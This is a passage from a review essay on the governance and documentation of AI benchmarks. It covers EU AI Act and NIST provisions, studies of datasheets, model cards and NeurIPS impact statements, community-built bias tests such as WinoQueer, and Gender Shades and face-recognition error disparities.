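These cases suggest that a retirement notice should give the reason, list the known copies and state whether people may still use old results. An auditor also has to search for derived datasets, which may have different names. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues), a review of about 110 studies, cites a finding that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from other domains, so the original creators may not recognise many of the uses.

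### Laws and official guidance

Eriksson and colleagues, of the European Commission's research service, list the provisions of the EU AI Act that concern benchmarks. The one that mentions stakeholders, Article 15(2), covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. It requires the Commission to work with relevant stakeholders and with measurement and benchmarking authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. Article 15 does not define "relevant stakeholder" or give affected people a right to take part, so the Commission could comply by consulting only companies and technical bodies.

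Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose, and their providers to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. It doesn't prescribe a benchmark, so Branford and Kraft slightly overstate the requirement when they write that the Act requires benchmarking of these systems. The rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

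The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under Article 51(1) and Annex XIII, the Commission can use benchmark results to help decide whether a model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk, a classification that brings extra duties. The Act also presumes such capability above a certain amount of training computation, so a low score wouldn't necessarily free a company from those duties. This use of scores relies on them to show what a model can do in absolute terms, and Hardy and colleagues' interviewees trusted such claims much less than comparisons between models.

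In the US, NIST has drafted voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models (AI 800-2) and took comments on it until 31 March 2026. According to a comment from Princeton University, the draft guidance is for evaluators to define their objectives first and then choose benchmarks that meet them. An evaluator who does this has completed much of the first step of a score-use audit. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups welcomed the attempt to make evaluations more valid and asked NIST to expand it.

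Official guidance offers less help with what people may conclude from a score. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published recommendations on running evaluations that explicitly left out how to interpret the results. In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on another draft, AI 200-2, and invited responses from readers of evaluation reports, the people who most need help with interpretation.

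NIST has also begun to run its own tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary program in which NIST grades models on data it does not release. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warned against reading too much into early results, because the first version contains few datasets and tasks. An auditor could check the first advertisements that quote a NIST score against that warning.

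### Who could do the audits

A benchmark's makers know best what they built it to measure, but they benefit when more people use it. Academics can search papers, model reports and advertisements to see how scores are used, and Singh and colleagues showed that outsiders can uncover private tests. Specialist evaluation firms have the skills to audit this use, though Dave and colleagues note that some are paid by, or sell services to, the companies they evaluate. One group of evaluators has proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation, covering access to models, payments that depend on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside.

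None of these auditors can easily see purchasing decisions, abandoned tests or the exact version of a model behind a score. They often have no other party's result to compare a score with, since 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards audit had results from only one party. Funding can also stay hidden, as it did with FrontierMath. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what developers disclose about energy use and data workers' pay.

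Regulators could demand some of this information, and public bodies could publish their own part without waiting for a new law. A city that relies on a benchmark to choose software could name the benchmark, its version, the score and the decision in about a paragraph of the tender documents. This would help the people with the least information. Someone whose application for housing support went wrong can't question a score without knowing that the city relied on one.

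## Whether documentation changes what people do

Writing down value judgements could affect the people who write the record, the people who read it and, through them, the systems that developers build or buy. The effect on systems matters most. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), the proposal by Gebru and colleagues, listed benefits ranging from helping people select suitable data to reducing unwanted bias in finished systems.

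Nearly all the experiments concern documentation for datasets or models. Sokol and colleagues showed sample benchmark cards to ten users and collected their opinions, but there seems to be no published experiment that gave a benchmark's documentation to some people and not to others.

Some of the findings should carry over to benchmarks, because a benchmark contains a dataset. An engineer who spots a gap in training data after reading a datasheet could probably spot one in test data too. But people who use benchmark scores usually see only a number on a leaderboard or in an advertisement, and may never open the documentation. The value judgements are also harder to see than a flaw in the data, such as a set of photographs in which most of the faces are white. A reader can't tell from a score that the benchmark's makers counted a missed insult as three errors.

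### How documentation might work and what gets in the way

Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed formats and 22 empirical studies, mostly on data and models. They identified four ways in which documentation could help:

- It tells people who use a dataset or model what it is for and what could go wrong.
- It helps teams work together on risks, for instance when engineers and lawyers need the same facts.
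- It makes the writers think about ethics while they can still change something.
- It supports good practice generally, because auditors and risk managers need something to check.

They also found four kinds of obstacle. Organisations give people too little time and reward for writing documents. The people who write them and the people who need them often work in separate teams and rarely talk. Staff may not recognise an ethical problem, or may lack the power to act on it. Many forms don't fit the way people already work.

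Only eight of the 37 proposals included evidence of how they worked in practice. Winecoff and Bogen looked for informative publications rather than trying to collect every one, so their review can't show how common each obstacle is. But it helps explain why a format that succeeds in a one-hour experiment, where participants have no other tasks, might fail in a company.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

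The most detailed experiment on readers is by Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*. Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning or were studying it and gave them a fictional assignment, in which a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras and later recognise repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". Each participant received 171 photographs and had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use them, thinking aloud throughout. Boyd had deliberately chosen an unbalanced set, in which about 71% of the photographs showed men and 89% showed white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet.

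Seven of the 11 participants with a datasheet (64%) raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one (33%). The gap is large, but the groups are tiny. If the datasheet had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

The recordings are more persuasive than the totals because they show people reacting to particular entries. Ten of the 11 opened the datasheet, although several complained about its length, and four raised their first issue while reading it. One participant joked about most of the questions until reaching the answer that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs, then said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." All four participants who suggested looking for a different dataset had a datasheet, but one person without a datasheet considered stopping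 the whole project.

The experiment has some weaknesses besides its size. The datasheet stated that the photographs came from a source dominated by white men and that the people in them might not have consented, so participants could repeat what they had read. A real datasheet might be much less frank. Boyd decided which remarks counted as being about ethics, and could see from the recordings who had a datasheet. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many engineers were probably more alert than usual to racial bias and policing.

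After each session, Boyd interviewed the participant and eventually asked outright about ethical or legal issues. By the end, all 12 people without a datasheet had named at least one. They knew about such problems but hadn't mentioned them, perhaps because they considered them outside the task. Asking a single question takes a few seconds and may provide much of the benefit of a datasheet, at least for well-known problems. Boyd suggests asking such questions at irregular intervals, since people who hear the same one at every meeting may learn to say no.

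Datasheets can also reassure people too easily. One participant took the datasheet's existence as a sign that someone had already raised the concerns about the data. This participant still read critically and thought about ethics for longer than anyone else in the study, but a busier reader might not have looked further.

### Short cards, long reports and what people like

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on document format in which 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public each wrote an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. Some read a full report on the system's risks and benefits, and others read a short card that presented them in plain terms. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

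This is good evidence for brevity, but everyone in the experiment had a document, so the experiment can't show whether a card is better than no document. A well-argued email can still recommend the wrong decision. Bogucka and colleagues also designed the card themselves and chose a task that suited it.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which documentation format works. Bogucka and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts found longer model cards harder to understand, although the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Yet *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 15 of 23 responses favoured the more detailed versions of a card. The paper cautions that the pilot is not definitive evidence that anyone would work better with its format.

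### Model cards and downloads

In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues tested documentation outside the laboratory. A model card is a document that describes a model's training, performance, intended uses and limits. Hugging Face displays a card on a model's page if the developer has written one. In November 2022 the researchers added detailed cards to 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the cards, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The researchers left the pages of 92 similar models unchanged for comparison.

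They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the change. To stop the most popular models from dominating the result, they divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average. They estimated the effect with a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in the models with new cards − change in the comparison models

Suppose downloads rise by 15% among the models with new cards and by 5% among the others. The estimated effect of the cards is 10 percentage points, assuming that downloads in the first group would also have risen by 5% without them. If they would have risen by more than 5% anyway, the estimate is too high.

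The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, with very different results.

| | Models | Change in downloads with new cards | Change in comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 26 | +2.2% (95% interval: −1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% |
| Second batch | 16 | +29.0% (95% interval: +10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change |

In the first batch, the estimated effect was slightly below zero. In the second, the difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.01). A simple average over all 42 models gives a rise of about 12%, nearly all of it from the 16 models in the second batch.

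Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch, because fewer people were downloading models. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both batches, and a general fall in downloads should have affected the comparison models too. The small sample, which they also mention, is a better explanation. With 16 models, a few that happened to become popular could produce most of a 29% rise.

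Even a reliable rise in downloads wouldn't show that people made better decisions. A card that includes a few lines of working code makes a model easier to try, whether or not it suits the user's purpose. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models on Hugging Face, found that the documentation features most associated with popularity help people understand a model, try it, trace it to related work and cite it. The features it analysed didn't distinguish cards that explain a model's limits from cards that are merely long. An honest warning could also reduce downloads. If a hospital picks another model because a card says this one is unreliable on medical text, the card has worked but would count as a failure by Liang and colleagues' measure.

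The same caution applies to their survey of the whole site. In October 2022, about 43% of the site's 74,970 models had a card, and those models received 90.5% of all downloads. Cards may attract users, but developers whose models are already popular also have more reason to write them.

### What people write when nobody insists

Liang and colleagues' survey also shows which parts of a card people fill in. Of the 32,111 cards, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Only 2.0% had a section on environmental impact, and software had generated about 85% of those sections. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations.

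Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, read a random sample of 378 model cards from July 2022 and found only one (0.3%) with a section on ethical considerations. Of the 321 cards they read for datasets, which are closer to benchmarks, only 12% gave information about the annotators, so most did not tell readers whose judgements were in the labels. These figures are four years old, but they show that a template alone did not get people to write about values. A study cited in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) likewise found that developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented.

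A better tool might help people document their models. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) introduces DocML, a tool for the notebooks in which data scientists write code and comments side by side. It displays the headings of a model card next to the code, explains what belongs under each and links to good examples. It also links each section to the code it describes and warns users about empty sections when they export the card. Designers call such reminders "nudges" because users can ignore them.

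The researchers randomly divided 16 people into two groups of eight, one with DocML and one without. All the participants had already heard of model cards. In one task, they chose between two models and improved a poor model card. In the other, they built a new model and updated the card. Each task took about 20 minutes.

Three of the eight people with DocML wrote about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. One described the sensitive information the model used and how it might affect two groups of people, while the other two recorded that the model used race and ethnicity. If the tool made no difference, all three would be in the DocML group by chance about 10% of the time. One of the three had a technical problem and couldn't use DocML until the end of the second task, so the tool may not be the reason that person wrote about ethics.

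DocML didn't make the cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three errors in the original card, so each group could make 24 corrections in total. The group with DocML made nine and the other group made ten. Bhat and colleagues say a laboratory is a poor place to test nudges, because they had just reminded everybody about model cards. In ordinary work, a reminder might have a larger effect on people who have forgotten the card, or none on people who have learned to ignore it.

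The study's result is relevant to benchmarks because the extra entries were about context and ethics, which creators often leave out. But writing down that a model uses race is only the first step in deciding whether it should. The study measured what people wrote in the card, and a benchmark team could similarly document a questionable weight clearly and still keep it.

### When a conference makes people write

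In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, both positive and negative. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words. The shortest statement was just "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words. Authors effectively declined to write a statement in 10% of all papers and 25% of theory papers, though the organisers had allowed this for very theoretical work.

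Authors wrote more readily about benefits than harms. On average, a statement contained words for "positive" 4.6 times and words for "negative" 3.6 times, and words for "strength" appeared about twice as often as words for "limitation". Word counts are a crude measure of tone, but authors had a reason to emphasize benefits because they wanted reviewers to accept their papers. Ashurst and colleagues found some thoughtful statements and concluded that the requirement can promote reflection. They had no comparison group, so they can't say how many of those authors would have thought about the same issues anyway. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), authors had little official guidance that first year and might have written better statements with more.

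A separate ethics review had clearer consequences. Technical reviewers could flag papers, and those that were otherwise strong went to a group of ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic datasets. This is some of the best evidence that an ethics requirement can change research, but the change came from people with the power to reject a paper. The review also affected very few of the more than 9,000 submissions reported in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020).

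In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with its checklist. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a technical paper on another subject, reprints the instructions, under which the organisers reject any submission without the checklist and ask reviewers to consider the answers. These rules give authors a reason to complete the checklist, but not necessarily to reconsider their work.

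*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feedback would make authors take the checklist more seriously. Before the 2024 deadline, authors could upload a draft to a program that used GPT-4 to compare their answers with the paper and suggest improvements. Authors submitted 234 papers to the program. A survey afterwards received 78 responses. More than 70% of respondents said they would revise the paper or their answers, and 35 described specific changes. In 40 cases authors submitted a paper twice, and the second version usually gave longer justifications for the answers.

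These numbers probably overstate the benefit. People who volunteer to have their checklist examined care about it more than most, and those who found the program useless had less reason to answer the survey. Goldberg and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the revisions to the program. Longer justifications also aren't necessarily better. When the researchers had an AI rewrite the justifications, the program judged them more leniently, even when the new text was made up. Of the 52 people who described problems with the program, 20 said it was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. Newer models would make fewer mistakes when checking, but they would also write more convincing false justifications.

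### From documents to systems

None of these studies followed a finished system through deployment. Boyd's participants suggested finding other data, but nobody built the jewellery shops' software. Bhat and colleagues looked at what people wrote, and Liang and colleagues counted downloads. The closest evidence of a change to a real product is that authors may have removed datasets from NeurIPS papers, but those datasets were research materials.

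Documentation may still affect systems, but the effect is hard to detect. A hospital, for example, buys a model once, months after someone has read a document, and for many other reasons. Documents can also be useful when hardly anyone reads them, since an auditor investigating a harmful product may need to know who chose a weight and why. That is a reason to keep an accurate record, but it doesn't support the common promise that documentation will lead ordinary users to choose better models.

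### A trial for benchmarks

A trial could test that promise directly. Researchers should recruit people who choose software for organisations and randomly assign them to three groups. Everyone would read about an organisation that needs a model, such as the political debate site in the toxicity example, and receive several models' scores on a benchmark and a short description of the technical facts.

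| Group | What participants get besides the scores and technical facts |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Nothing |
| Record | The benchmark's value judgements, with reasons, rejected alternatives and ruled-out uses |
| Question | "Which mistakes would hurt your users most, and does this score count them?" |

The third group is included because a question alone was enough to make Boyd's participants think of ethical problems. The record could have several levels of detail. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), for example, describes a platform where readers start with a plain "AI Nutrition Label" and can go on to definitions, sources and individual judgements.

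The main outcome would be whether participants choose the model that works best for the organisation. The researchers would identify that model beforehand by testing every model on the organisation's own material and weighting the errors as its users would. For the debate site, the right choice might be classifier B, although A scores highest on the benchmark. The highest-scoring model should be the right choice in half of the cases, because otherwise a record that merely made people distrust that model would seem to help them.

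The trial would have to be much larger than Boyd's or Bhat and colleagues'. Suppose half of the comparison group choose the right model, and the record raises this to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 170 people in each of the three groups, or about 510 in total. This is feasible, since Bogucka and colleagues recruited 235. If the record did no better than the question, benchmark makers could put the question next to the score and keep the full record for auditors. If neither helped, the promised benefit to ordinary users would look doubtful.

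A trial of how documentation affects the people who write it would randomise whole teams, because colleagues talk to one another. A conference could ask half of the teams that register a new benchmark to record each value judgement on the day they make it, and the rest to fill in the usual checklist at the end. Experts who don't know which group each team is in would then compare the early and final versions of each benchmark. They would judge whether any changes to the tasks, labels and weights made the benchmark better suited to its stated purpose, regardless of the length of the team's record.

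Neither trial would show what happens when people come across a record in their ordinary work. A site that hosts benchmarks could test this by repeating Liang and colleagues' experiment with a better outcome measure. It could ask the makers of 200 benchmarks to list the uses they rule out, publish the lists for 100 chosen at random and keep the others private for a year. Auditors would then sample the papers and advertisements that cite each benchmark and count the uses its makers had ruled out. Makers in both groups would have to write their lists at the start so that auditors could count violations in each group.

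## Whether involving communities changes results

Involving communities in a benchmark is supposed to change what it tests, which should in turn change how models rank, what developers fix and what happens to people. Researchers have studied these steps separately, with different benchmarks and comparison groups. The best evidence about what developers do comes from an audit that involved no community.

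### What a survey added to a test for bias

For *WinoQueer*, a test for bias against LGBTQ+ people, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them. They recruited respondents through university mailing lists, online groups and social media. They defined harm broadly, including distress, bullying, violence, and lost money or jobs. They asked separately about stereotypes concerning LGBTQ+ people in general, the respondent's gender identity, their sexual orientation, and the two together.

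Felkner and colleagues read every answer, sorted them by identity and turned the most common themes into 182 phrases. These themes included claims that gay people have family problems and that trans people are predators. They then combined the phrases with names, pronouns and 11 sentence templates to make 45,540 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differ only in whom they describe, as in "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful".

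WinoQueer borrows this format from CrowS-Pairs. CrowS-Pairs treats being LGBTQ+ as a single category, so a developer can't use it to find out whether a model is biased against bisexual people or lesbians in particular. Its items came from crowdworkers in the general public. WinoQueer divides its sentences among nine identity groups and uses stereotypes that members of those groups reported.

This is good evidence that the survey produced a different benchmark, but the comparison is with benchmarks that other teams had already published. A team that knew the research on prejudice against bisexual people might have written many of the same sentences without a survey. The respondents were mostly American and younger than LGBTQ+ people as a whole, and Black, Hispanic and Native American people were underrepresented. The survey will therefore have missed some harms too.

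Johnson and colleagues compared their community rubrics with ones that GPT-4o wrote, not with the work of a conventional benchmark team. Hamna and colleagues list features that distinguish Samiksha from five other medical datasets, such as its coverage of Indian culture, but they had no conventionally built benchmark as a control.

### Whether models score or rank differently

WinoQueer scores a model by how probable it finds each sentence. A program takes the words that the two sentences in a pair share and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives them:

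score of a sentence = log P(first shared word) + … + log P(last shared word)

A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which it scores the sentence about LGBTQ+ people higher. At 50, the model favours neither version overall. All 20 models that Felkner and colleagues tested scored above 50. The average was 66.5, so the models favoured the stereotype about LGBTQ+ people about twice as often as the same statement about straight or cisgender (not transgender) people.

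The separate scores for each group can change which model looks better.

| Model | All pairs | Pairs about transgender people | Pairs about asexual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (cased) | 64.4 | 91.7 | 33.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 55.8 | 27.2 | 97.3 |

GPT-2 medium has the better overall score, but it favours the stereotype in nearly every pair about asexual people. A developer with a single score for all LGBTQ+ people would miss this. Differences this large could also partly reflect how a model handles an uncommon word like "asexual", which raises doubts about the measure.

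Felkner and colleagues didn't run CrowS-Pairs or any other conventional benchmark on the same models, so their results can't show whether the survey changed the ranking. They show only that the models' ranking differs between the groups the survey distinguishes. Even a different ranking on CrowS-Pairs would be hard to interpret, because the BenchHub team changed rankings just by altering the mix of subject areas, with no community involved.

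Wikibench comes closer to the right comparison, because scoring two models against Wikipedia editors' labels reversed their order from the developers' own tests. But the editors had answered a different question from the one in those tests, so their involvement may not explain the reversal.

### Training on what people write about themselves

A year before WinoQueer, *Towards WinoQueer* (Felkner, Chang and colleagues, 2022) predicted that text by queer people would reduce a model's bias more than news articles about them would. The researchers presented this as a testable version of the idea that communities should be directly involved in efforts to reduce discrimination against them.

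Felkner and colleagues tested the prediction on 16 models. They further trained one copy of each model on about 119,000 news articles and another copy on about 4.3 million tweets. Each collection contained about 4.1 million sentences.

| Version of the models | Average bias score | Average distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5 | 16.5 |
| Trained further on news | 57.2 | 9.2 |
| Trained further on tweets | 49.5 | 7.5 |

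The average score fell by 9.3 points with news and 17.0 with tweets. (The paper gives slightly larger drops because it subtracts from the wrong starting score for one model.) Of the 16 models, 14 scored lower with tweets than with news.

The average of 49.5 is close to the ideal of 50 only because large errors in both directions cancel out. After training on tweets, half of the models scored below 50, meaning they favoured the stereotypes when the sentences were about straight or cisgender people. Felkner and colleagues say it isn't yet clear what scores below 50 mean. If any distance from 50 counts as a fault, the tweets' advantage over the news shrinks from 7.7 points to 1.7.

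It's also uncertain whether the tweet writers' identity made the difference. The researchers found the tweets by searching for anti-trans bill numbers and for hashtags popular with the bills' opponents, such as #transrightsarehumanrights, so a straight supporter could have written any of them. The tweets also differ from news in opinion, length and style. The experiment didn't include further training on tweets about an unrelated subject, which would have shown how much of the change came from style alone.

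Further training reduced stereotypes about nonbinary and asexual people much less than those about LGBTQ+ people in general, and training on the news made the scores for asexual people worse on average.

The original models and the copies trained on news are good comparisons for testing whether this kind of training changes WinoQueer scores. The experiment doesn't show that anyone got better treatment from a chatbot. Felkner and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't prove the stereotypes are absent. The models in this part of the study were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and none of the changes went into a commercial product.

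### Gender Shades and the companies it named

Commercial products changed after Gender Shades, a 2018 audit in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The researchers chose the task and the groups themselves, and a dermatologist rated skin types. The audit is therefore evidence about publishing the results of a benchmark whose makers thought carefully about values, but it doesn't show whether community participation changes results.

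Buolamwini and Gebru's most important value judgement in building the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark was whom to include. They wanted enough people in each group to compare error rates, whatever the group's share of a product's users. They used photographs of members of parliament, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin. In other face datasets of the time, as few as 22.5% of the faces were women's and as few as 5.4% were darker-skinned.

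An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a classifier gets 30% of darker-skinned women wrong and 1% of everyone else, and p is the share of darker-skinned women in the test:

overall error = p × 30% + (1 − p) × 1%

If a classifier has an error rate of 30% on one group and 1% on everyone else, its overall error rate depends on how much of the test that group makes up. If the group makes up 5% of the test, the overall error rate is about 2.5% and the classifier looks good. If it makes up 25%, the overall error rate is about 8.3%. Buolamwini and Gebru also reported results for each group separately, so readers could see a high error rate in one group whatever its share of the test.

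They ran the tests in May 2017, sent the companies the results that December and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

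| Company | Named in 2018 | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

Error rates fell the most for darker-skinned women at all three named companies, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. These women still had the highest error rate at every company, and IBM's updated service misclassified about one in six of them.

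The audit influenced other researchers as well. Teleki and colleagues say it directly inspired a 2020 audit of speech recognition.

### Why the named companies improved

The companies might have improved anyway, because the technology was advancing quickly. The results for Amazon and Kairos are evidence against this, since a general advance should have helped them too. But nobody had tested their services in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. They were also an odd comparison group, because Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos partly because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, and Amazon because of the news that police were using its software.

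The pattern of improvement is weak evidence that the companies concentrated on the groups in the audit. Error rates for lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points, but these men had hardly any errors left to correct, so almost any advance would have helped darker-skinned women more. IBM and Microsoft provided better evidence when they announced their updates, because both mentioned Gender Shades.

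General progress can also narrow gaps between groups. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* (May 2026) reports that average errors and differences between groups are both falling among the newest programs that estimate age from a face. But NIST publishes those programs' results, so auditing may also have contributed to the gains.

Publicity probably mattered a lot. The New York Times covered Gender Shades, and the researchers released a video and a website. Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several competitors at once pressured each to keep up. Their study can't separate the effect of this pressure from that of the information in the benchmark, because every company that received the results early also knew they would become public. A patients' group with a good benchmark but no press coverage therefore can't count on the same response.

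The companies could also have tuned their software to the benchmark. They couldn't have trained on its photographs, which they didn't have during this period, but the paper explained how to build a similar set, and IBM did so. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0% on the original. Nobody repeated the comparison on an independent set of faces, so it isn't clear how far the improvements extended beyond portraits like these.

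The timing and the companies' own statements make it likely that the audit prompted at least some of the improvement. The size of its effect is uncertain because the study covers only three named companies and two others, and it has no earlier results for those two.

### Face recognition since the audit

Gender Shades tested software that guesses gender, whereas the systems that have led to wrongful arrests compare a face with photographs of known people. A false positive occurs when such a system matches two different people. The opposite error, such as a phone failing to recognise its owner, is usually just a nuisance on a phone, but NIST points out that a false positive in a database search puts the wrong person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny.

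NIST regularly tests these systems. In the tests described in *FRTE Demographics*, it compares photographs of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It uses one threshold for everyone, which is the similarity score above which the system declares a match. NIST sets this threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 of these comparisons produce a false match overall, then calculates the false match rate for each group.

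*Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that the rate of missed matches between good photographs fell by a factor of three from 2020 to 2025. But false positive rates still differ widely between demographic groups. In NIST's data from March 2025, the most accurate system wrongly matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, compared with about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Averaged over the ten best systems, the false positive rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men.

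These ratios compare the highest and lowest error rates of a very accurate technology, and NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. Mislabelled photographs can also count as false matches, and mislabelling may be more common in some countries than in others. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the difference between racial groups was closer to a factor of 1.5 in practice. The Federation still thinks the ratios matter, because error rates rise for everyone when the pictures come from surveillance cameras.

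The differences aren't inevitable. NIST's slides *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (December 2025) report results from searches of a database of about 350,000 people. One program's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. For another program, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

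Some of this difference comes from the database, which contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women and so offered more chances for a false match. If false positives rise in proportion to the number of similar people in the database, this imbalance explains a ratio of about 3.4. After accounting for it, the second program's results might barely differ between the two groups, while the first program's would still differ by a factor of about 60. NIST warns against applying the figures to other databases.

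The Federation also followed eight companies that had submitted at least four versions of their software to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced the differences by region, sex and age. SenseTime's differences grew, and the other companies had mixed results. All eight took the same public test, so publishing results by group doesn't guarantee improvement. It can still help a company that wants to improve. The chief scientist who disputed the size of the ratios said NIST's tests had helped his company find and reduce such differences.

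### What happens to people

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, uses a casino to show how a rare error becomes a frequent one. Patrick Grother, who works on these tests at NIST, gives a simple approximation:

false alarms = people searched × people in the database × false match rate

If a casino uses a camera to check 10,000 visitors a day against 500 known cheats, a false match rate of one in a million produces about five false alarms a day. If the rate for those visitors were 20 times as high, there would be about 100.

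Developers can lower the false match rate, but the system's owner decides whom to search and whom to put in the database. Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for shoplifters, mainly in shops in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods. Employees followed, searched or expelled customers because of false matches. The Federal Trade Commission found that the company had not tested the system's accuracy or trained its staff properly, and banned it from using face recognition in its shops for five years. A system with a better benchmark score would have produced fewer false matches, but it would not have changed where Rite Aid put the cameras.

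The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the US as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail after police ran a search on a grainy picture of a partly hidden face and then steered the victim of the crime towards identifying him. The Federation attributes many of these errors as much to careless investigation as to the software.

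Nine cases can't show whether the audits reduced harm, because other cases may be undocumented and the number of police searches is unknown. More accurate software can also lead to more errors in total if more organisations use it.

Companies and governments restricted face recognition. In June 2020 IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a national law. Civil rights groups and members of Congress had cited the Gender Shades audit in letters, but the companies acted during nationwide protests against racism, so the audit was only one of several influences.

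To address the weaknesses the audit had revealed, IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this use. Efforts to include a group in a dataset can therefore harm its members if nobody asks them first.

### A comparison that could isolate participation

A trial could separate the effect of participation from the effects of extra time, expert advice and publicity. Suppose 20 small teams each write a benchmark for chatbots that advise people on housing support. Each team gets the same budget and writes a rubric and 300 questions, with the same mix of topics. When the drafts are finished, the organisers store a copy of each that nobody can change.

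The organisers then randomly split the teams into two groups. Ten teams revise their drafts with people who have applied for housing support, and these applicants have the final say on the wording of questions, the criteria and the weights. The other ten spend the same amount of money and time revising with housing specialists. Without this second group, any improvement might be due only to the extra month of work on the draft.

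| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the content change? | Other applicants, who don't know which group a test came from, check how many failures from a file of real complaints it would detect |
| Did the rankings change? | Run 30 models on every draft and every final version, and compare the two rankings |
| Did developers fix more? | Give engineers identical copies of one model and private results from one of the final tests, and let them improve it for a month |
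| Did people benefit? | Let new applicants use the improved models, and count how many learn correctly what they can claim and how |

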